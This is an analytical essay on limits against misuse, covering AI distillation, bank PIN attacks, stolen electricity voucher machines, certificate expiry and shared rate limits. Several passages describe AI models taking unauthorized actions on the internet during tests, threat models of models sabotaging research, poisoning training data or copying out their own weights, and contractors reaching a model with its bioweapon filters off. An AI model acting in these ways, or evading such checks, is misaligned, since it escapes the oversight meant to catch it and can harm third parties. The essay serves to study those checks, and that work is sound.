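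Both sides also benefit from their own account. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports limits on selling advanced chips to China. If its rivals owe their progress to distillation, that progress is weaker evidence that the chip limits have failed. Chinese developers naturally prefer to credit their own engineering. The evidence supports the view that distillation helped several of them substantially, but not that it was the main cause of their progress.

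Distillation itself is not illegal, though paying for it with stolen cards is. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict distillation in their terms of use, but these are hard to enforce against a foreign company that hides its identity.

### An AI that runs on the weights itself

A model can also do harm through its own actions, and it may have more opportunity inside the company that built it than any customer has. In its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says its staff used the model heavily for coding, generating data and agentic work. A model in that position can do harm without a copy of its weights if it can direct the computers that already run them.

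Anthropic's August 2026 risk report considers eight ways such a model could contribute to a catastrophe, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026). Only one, which Anthropic calls self-exfiltration, involves the model getting its own weights out and operating independently. The other seven are doing safety research badly on purpose, sabotaging particular projects, hiding flaws in code, corrupting the data used to train later models, running inside the company without authorization, undermining research at other AI companies, and undermining decisions in major governments.

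Limits on outgoing data defend against self-exfiltration but offer little protection against the other seven dangers, because a model can write bad code or corrupt training data without sending its weights anywhere. Anthropic's roadmap sets a broader goal of having central records of all its critical AI development work by January 2027, with AI systems checking them for worrying behaviour by people and models.

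Anthropic rates the overall risk as low, partly because it thinks its current models are bad at pursuing harmful plans in secret. It previously rated the risk "very low", and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that it raised the rating because of recent cybersecurity incidents.

In three of these incidents, Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that an outside company had misconfigured the test environment, which gave the models internet access. Anthropic had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking for the tests. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorized actions on the internet, though the testers had intended it to have internet access.

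The models were taking part in hacking tests, so the incidents are weak evidence that a model would turn against its developer, but better evidence about how quickly a developer would notice. According to Mowshowitz, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in one evaluation, and Anthropic discovered this only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. He therefore doubts Anthropic's argument that it would catch a model trying to copy itself, and sees no reason to assume the company could limit the damage if its most capable model got out.

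### What switching off can stop

An owner who withholds a model's weights can still switch the model off, but withholding them does little to limit what the model does while it is running. The harm depends heavily on when the owner discovers the misuse, as an incident in 2026 shows. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get a key to its API. They used Mythos Preview and other models for purposes outside their assigned work.

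The contractors' route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody had taken the weights, so the contractors lost access to the model. If they had copied the weights, they could still be running it. But if any of them had received instructions for making a weapon, they would still have those instructions.

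If a model works inside the company, the owner may have to find every place it is running before switching it off. Even then, any newer models trained on its data stay in use until someone checks them.

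## Which limits on use have kept the harm small?

The limits with the best record are those a device enforces automatically, such as prepaid credit in an electricity vending machine or an expiry date on a certificate. Limits that rely on a person to read a request or notice something odd have failed more often. Even an automatic limit can fail if it counts the wrong thing, as happened in the attack on bank PINs.

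### What a lunch break is worth

The harm from misuse depends on how much each successful use can do, how many uses the attacker manages before someone stops them, and how long the results keep working. If there are n successful uses, each does harm h per day, and the results last d days, the total is roughly

H = n × h × d.

At DigiNotar, one false certificate did nearly all the known harm because it kept working for more than three weeks after the attack in Iran began. When a dishonest bank programmer works out PINs by sending altered tables to a hardware security module (HSM), the harm depends mainly on how many PINs the programmer works out.

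An HSM that makes 60 checks a second can make 108,000 in a half-hour lunch break. That is enough to find about 22 PINs by plain guessing, at about 5,000 checks each, or about 7,200 with the attack, at 15 checks each. With a forged card and a PIN, a thief could withdraw about £300 a day, so a day's withdrawals would total about £6,500 from guessing and £2.16 million from the attack. Bond and Zieliński round the attack's yield to 7,000 PINs and £2.1 million, and give 24 PINs for guessing.

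They also estimated that a single thief could withdraw only £30,000 to £50,000 a day, using 100 to 170 cards at cash machines. At that rate, one person would need six to ten weeks to collect the full £2.1 million, and some customers would surely complain before then. The daily withdrawal limit would therefore have protected the bank more than anything in the HSM did.

If the bank slows the HSM to six checks a second, both yields fall tenfold and the attack brings in £216,000. The bank could instead keep the speed but allow only three checks per account during the half hour. Three yes-or-no answers have only 2³ = 8 possible combinations, so if all PINs are equally likely, they can identify the right PIN in at most 8 cases out of 10,000. The programmer can spread the 108,000 checks over 36,000 accounts, but can expect to get at most 29 PINs.

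| Limit | PINs by guessing | PINs by the attack | One day's withdrawals after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 7,200 | £2.16 million |
| A tenth of the speed | 2 | 720 | £216,000 |
| Three checks per account | 11 | at most 29 | at most £8,700 |
| Ten checks per account | 11 | at most 1,106 | at most £332,000 |

A cap of three checks per account limits the harm far more than slowing the checks does. A cap of ten may limit it less, because ten answers already reveal most of a PIN.

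The cap also has to last, because if it resets every day, the programmer can ask three questions about each of the 36,000 accounts every lunch break. After five days that makes 15 questions per account, enough to find about 36,000 PINs, the same total as with no cap. The bank would have gained a few days to notice the attack.

### Slow machines

In the 1980s, banks' hardware security modules (HSMs) were slow enough to limit PIN guessing without a deliberate rate limit. Guessing a PIN took at least ten minutes, so a programmer could find about three in a lunch break, and the banks expected customers to report missing money before the losses grew. Later HSMs were ten times faster, but the sums at risk from guessing were still small for a bank.

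The attack then made each check more than 300 times as useful for finding a PIN. Even on the slow machines of the 1980s, it would have found hundreds of PINs in half an hour. A rate limit restricts the number of requests, so it protects a secret only as long as the owner has correctly judged how much each request can reveal.

Rate limits work better when an attacker has to move something large. Limits on outgoing data can therefore protect a model's weights, but they are less useful for protecting a PIN, which contains only about 13 bits of information.

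### Credit inside the machine

Prepaid electricity has tested counters for decades. In South Africa, a customer buys a voucher with a 20-digit number that adds credit to one particular meter. According to *Monitoring and Metering*, a textbook chapter by Anderson, who worked on the system, criminals stole some of the shops' vending machines and used them to sell electricity in competition with the power company.

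The remedy was the credit counter inside each machine, which the power company reloads only after the shop has banked the cash.

A counter that limits use has to be as well protected as the keys. *S v Ndebele and Another* (Lamont, 2011), a South African High Court judgment, describes two types of voucher machine used by Eskom, the state power company. One stopped after printing a certain number of vouchers, but someone could tamper with the count so that the machine never reached its limit. The other was limited by the shop's prepaid credit. The case concerned five stolen machines, found in two flats, that had produced about 78,000 vouchers.

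Many of the old machines worked offline, so Eskom couldn't switch them off. In 2015 TechCentral reported an Eskom manager's testimony that a stolen machine would keep printing vouchers until 2024 unless someone found it. Eskom's spokesman put the losses at at least R400 million a year, though the trial concerned about 580 vouchers and an illegal profit of R264,600.

The stolen machines had an end date because of how the system stored time. The STS Association, which looks after the technical standard, explains that each number contains the minutes elapsed since 1 January 1993, stored in 24 binary digits. Those digits can count 2^24 minutes, or almost 32 years, so the count returned to zero on 24 November 2024. To keep the meters working, power companies had to change each meter's key, which also made the stolen machines' keys useless.

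Creamer Media's *Midvaal says all electricity prepaid meters in its areas of supply* (2024) reports that the Midvaal municipality's meters now reject vouchers from illegal sellers. The municipality's "buying index" rose from 85 to 90 percent after the change. The designers had not chosen the cutoff date to stop thieves, but it made the illegal vouchers unusable, which Eskom could not do remotely.

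Meanwhile, Eskom had moved its sales to a central server, which it first introduced in 2008, according to MyBroadband's *Eskom prepaid electricity system breached*. The server let the company control each sale as it happened, but it also gave criminals a more valuable target. Someone who stole a vending machine with a counter could use up only that machine's balance, whereas the server could create vouchers for any meter in Eskom's system.

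Insiders apparently used it to do so in bulk. BusinessTech's *Eskom's massive prepaid blunder* (2025) reports that the auditor-general found that someone had misused privileged access, and that missing logs and other weaknesses made the loss impossible to determine. In September 2025 Eskom said it had reduced the fraud to very low levels and dismissed some of the employees involved, according to BusinessTech's *Eskom reins in huge prepaid electricity blunder* (2025).

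### Needing more than one person

Bond and Anderson called the procedure for creating keys on some HSMs modelled on Visa's "a model of good practice". Three officials stand around the HSM while someone inserts a special physical key. The HSM prints three envelopes, each containing one part of the new key and a check value for the whole. The officials take them to the other bank, and the key goes live only if the three parts together match the check value.

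The IBM 4758 had a similar-looking feature that protected the key less well. Its owner could divide a key among any number of people, but everyone after the first used the same command to add a part, so any one of them could do the work of the rest. Even if the key was divided among five people, the first person had to conspire with only one of the others.

Neither procedure would have stopped the attack on PINs. Banks typically required several employees for sensitive commands, such as loading new keys, but let anyone with access to their main computer send routine ones, including PIN checks. Cash machines could not have operated if every PIN check had required a second person.

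A computer can check approvals much faster than it can collect them. In the talk *Hardening HSMs for Banking-Grade Crypto Wallets*, Aumasson, who co-founded a company that safeguards cryptocurrency for banks, warns that someone who steals a caller's credentials can usually send the hardware security module (HSM) any request, with no filtering. He describes having the HSM enforce the approval rule itself. Administrators sign a list of who must approve what, and the HSM checks the approvers' signatures before it signs a transaction.

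This protects against an intruder on the server, who can't fake the approvals. But it requires custom software, and a bug in that software could leak the HSM's secrets. It would not have helped Bybit, where the rightful approvers signed a request they had misunderstood.

### Do people read what they approve?

An approver needs to see what the device is actually about to do. Bond and Anderson thought the Visa module handled its most important keys more safely than the 4758, partly because it had its own terminal attached. Officials using the 4758 worked through an ordinary PC, so they also had to trust the PC's operating system and virus protection.

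But a trustworthy display is useful only if people read it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has traditionally asked users for permission before running commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests. That figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of the commands are probably safe.

An experiment in the same article gives stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and had them work with the agent on coding tasks. Once in each session, the researchers replaced a permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after they had seen 50 or more requests.

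An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. If each human reviewer independently catches 13.6 percent, two would catch 25 percent (1 − 0.864²), and it would take about 15 to match the automated check. Reviewers are unlikely to be independent in practice, since a command that looks routine to one will often look routine to another.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with the automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had little to lose in a test environment. People may be more careful with their own files, but many don't want to be asked at all. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips the requests.

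People pay more attention when they have fewer and larger decisions to make. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. This shows that they were reading the plans, but not that they would notice a dangerous one, since many of them probably just wanted the work done differently. An owner who wants human approval to be an effective check should probably ask for it rarely and let fixed rules handle the other decisions.

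### Expiry is more dependable than revocation

Revocation works only if someone discovers the misuse, the issuer revokes the certificate, and the user's browser receives notice of the revocation. At DigiNotar, all three steps failed for weeks. An expiry date is part of the certificate, so the browser needs only a clock to enforce it.

In April 2025 certificate authorities and browser makers voted to rely more on expiry by passing the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025). The authorities voted 25 to 0, with five abstentions, and all four participating browser makers voted in favour. *Ballot SC081v3* argues that expiry is "incredibly reliable", while services for checking revocation are slow, can be unreachable and often have incomplete information.

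According to Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming*, a website's certificate could last up to 398 days until March 2026. The maximum is now 200 days and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029.

Let's Encrypt, an authority that issues free certificates, went further in January 2026 and began offering all its customers certificates that last 160 hours, just over six days. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, explains that if someone steals a website's private key, many browsers may go on trusting the certificate until it expires, even if the owner revokes it. With Let's Encrypt's standard certificates, expiry could be up to 90 days away.

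The six-day certificates are optional because some website owners can't yet renew automatically. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* says that the vast majority of its certificates still last 90 days and that it will reduce the maximum to 45 days by February 2028.

The DigiNotar attack shows how short a certificate's lifetime must be to limit harm. The intruder obtained false certificates between 10 and 20 July 2011, and the large-scale attack ran from 4 to 29 August. A 47-day limit would have prevented very little, because the earliest certificates would have expired on 26 August and the latest on 5 September. Under a six-day limit, all of them would have expired by 27 July, before the attack began, and the intruder would have had to return to DigiNotar for new ones.

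An optional six-day certificate lifetime would not have limited the harm from a hacked authority, because someone who can get the authority to sign anything will ask for the longest lifetime that browsers accept. Protection against this depends on the maximum for everyone. Choosing a short lifetime does protect a website's owner against theft of the website's own key.

### Records that the user cannot alter

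The intruder at DigiNotar, a certificate authority, could delete the records of what its keys had signed, so browser makers wanted copies outside the authority's control. Under the resulting system, Certificate Transparency, an authority sends a preliminary version of each certificate to public logs run by independent organizations before issuing it. The logs return signed receipts, which the authority includes in the finished certificate. Many browsers reject a certificate without receipts from at least two logs.

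An intruder can still get a false certificate for Google, but these browsers won't accept it unless it's in logs that Google can read. The logs make the misuse visible to Google, the one party that knows which certificates it asked for, but they don't prevent it.

Public logs help only if someone, such as Google's engineers, checks them. In a similar case, a certificate authority called Fina issued 12 certificates between February 2024 and August 2025 for 1.1.1.1, an internet address belonging to the network company Cloudflare, without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said they were for internal testing. All 12 appeared in public logs, but Cloudflare admits in *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) that it didn't notice them until September 2025.

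Cloudflare runs some of these logs and sells a service that watches them. But its system didn't send alerts for certificates that covered IP addresses, and the company had not turned on alerts for all its domain names because it had so many certificates. It also mishandled two reports from outsiders before a message to a public mailing list got its attention.

Cloudflare could then search the logs for every certificate issued in its name and conclude that there were no others, which DigiNotar never managed to do. Microsoft, whose software trusted Fina, began blocking the certificates within about nine hours of hearing from Cloudflare, and Fina had revoked them all by the next morning. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had used them in an attack. It was also lucky that Fina had logged them. Most programs that look up internet addresses don't require receipts, so Fina could have issued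 working certificates without logging them.

Shorter certificate lifetimes make the logs harder to watch, since every renewal adds an entry. Cloudflare's monitoring service used to email customers about each entry. In *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available*, Yang and Nakarikanti quote a customer who turned the service off and wrote, "I wasn't even actually reading them by the end." Cloudflare now keeps a list of the keys it has created for customers and sends an alert only when a logged certificate contains a key that isn't on the list.

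Bond and Zieliński point out that an auditor would struggle to find 15 suspicious PIN checks among millions, and that some banks didn't keep central records of PIN checks at all. An alarm triggered by three wrong PINs in a row wouldn't have helped much either, because the programmer could send the questions just before the customer's own transactions, and each correct PIN would reset the count. Recording the table sent with each request would have made the attack much easier to spot, because a bank's genuine requests should nearly all use the same table.

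When the other limits have failed, records can also prove what happened. The stolen vending machines in Lamont's case had kept details of every voucher they printed, and neither side disputed them. Eskom's central system had no complete record, so the company didn't know how many illicit vouchers were in circulation or how much electricity they were worth, according to TechCentral.

### When one user becomes a thousand

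A limit on each session fails for the same reason as a limit that resets every day. If an HSM allowed three checks on an account per session, an attacker could make all 15 checks across five sessions and combine the answers. Five bank employees would have to find and trust one another before they could do this, while five copies of an AI agent can start within seconds of each other and work from the same instructions.

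The automated check in Claude Code has a limit for each session. After it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total, it goes back to asking the user. A programmer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually has three or four sessions open at once, which raises the total from 20 blocked actions to as many as 80. That hardly matters if an agent is merely stuck, but a company with 1,000 sessions could reach 20,000 blocked actions before the last session went back to asking. A limit on each account has the same weakness if accounts are easy to open, as Alibaba's thousands of Claude accounts showed.

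The alternative is to set one limit for all copies together. Suppose 100 agents look up customer records, and each may read 50 a day. If they all go wrong, they can expose 5,000 records in a day. If they normally need about 1,000 a day in total, a shared limit of 1,500 would cut the worst case by 70 percent.

However, on a day when customers need 2,000 look-ups, 500 will have to wait. One faulty agent could also use up the whole allowance and leave none for the other 99, so the company would need to keep the limit of 50 per agent as well.

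A shared limit is also harder to run. Aumasson explains that HSMs are easiest to manage when they keep no running record, because the owner can then run several side by side and send each request to whichever is free. A shared count has to be the same in all of them, but HSMs have little storage and are slow to read and write it. The owner needs at least two in case one fails. If the connection between them breaks, each can refuse requests, which stops the work, or continue with its own count, which could let through twice the limit.
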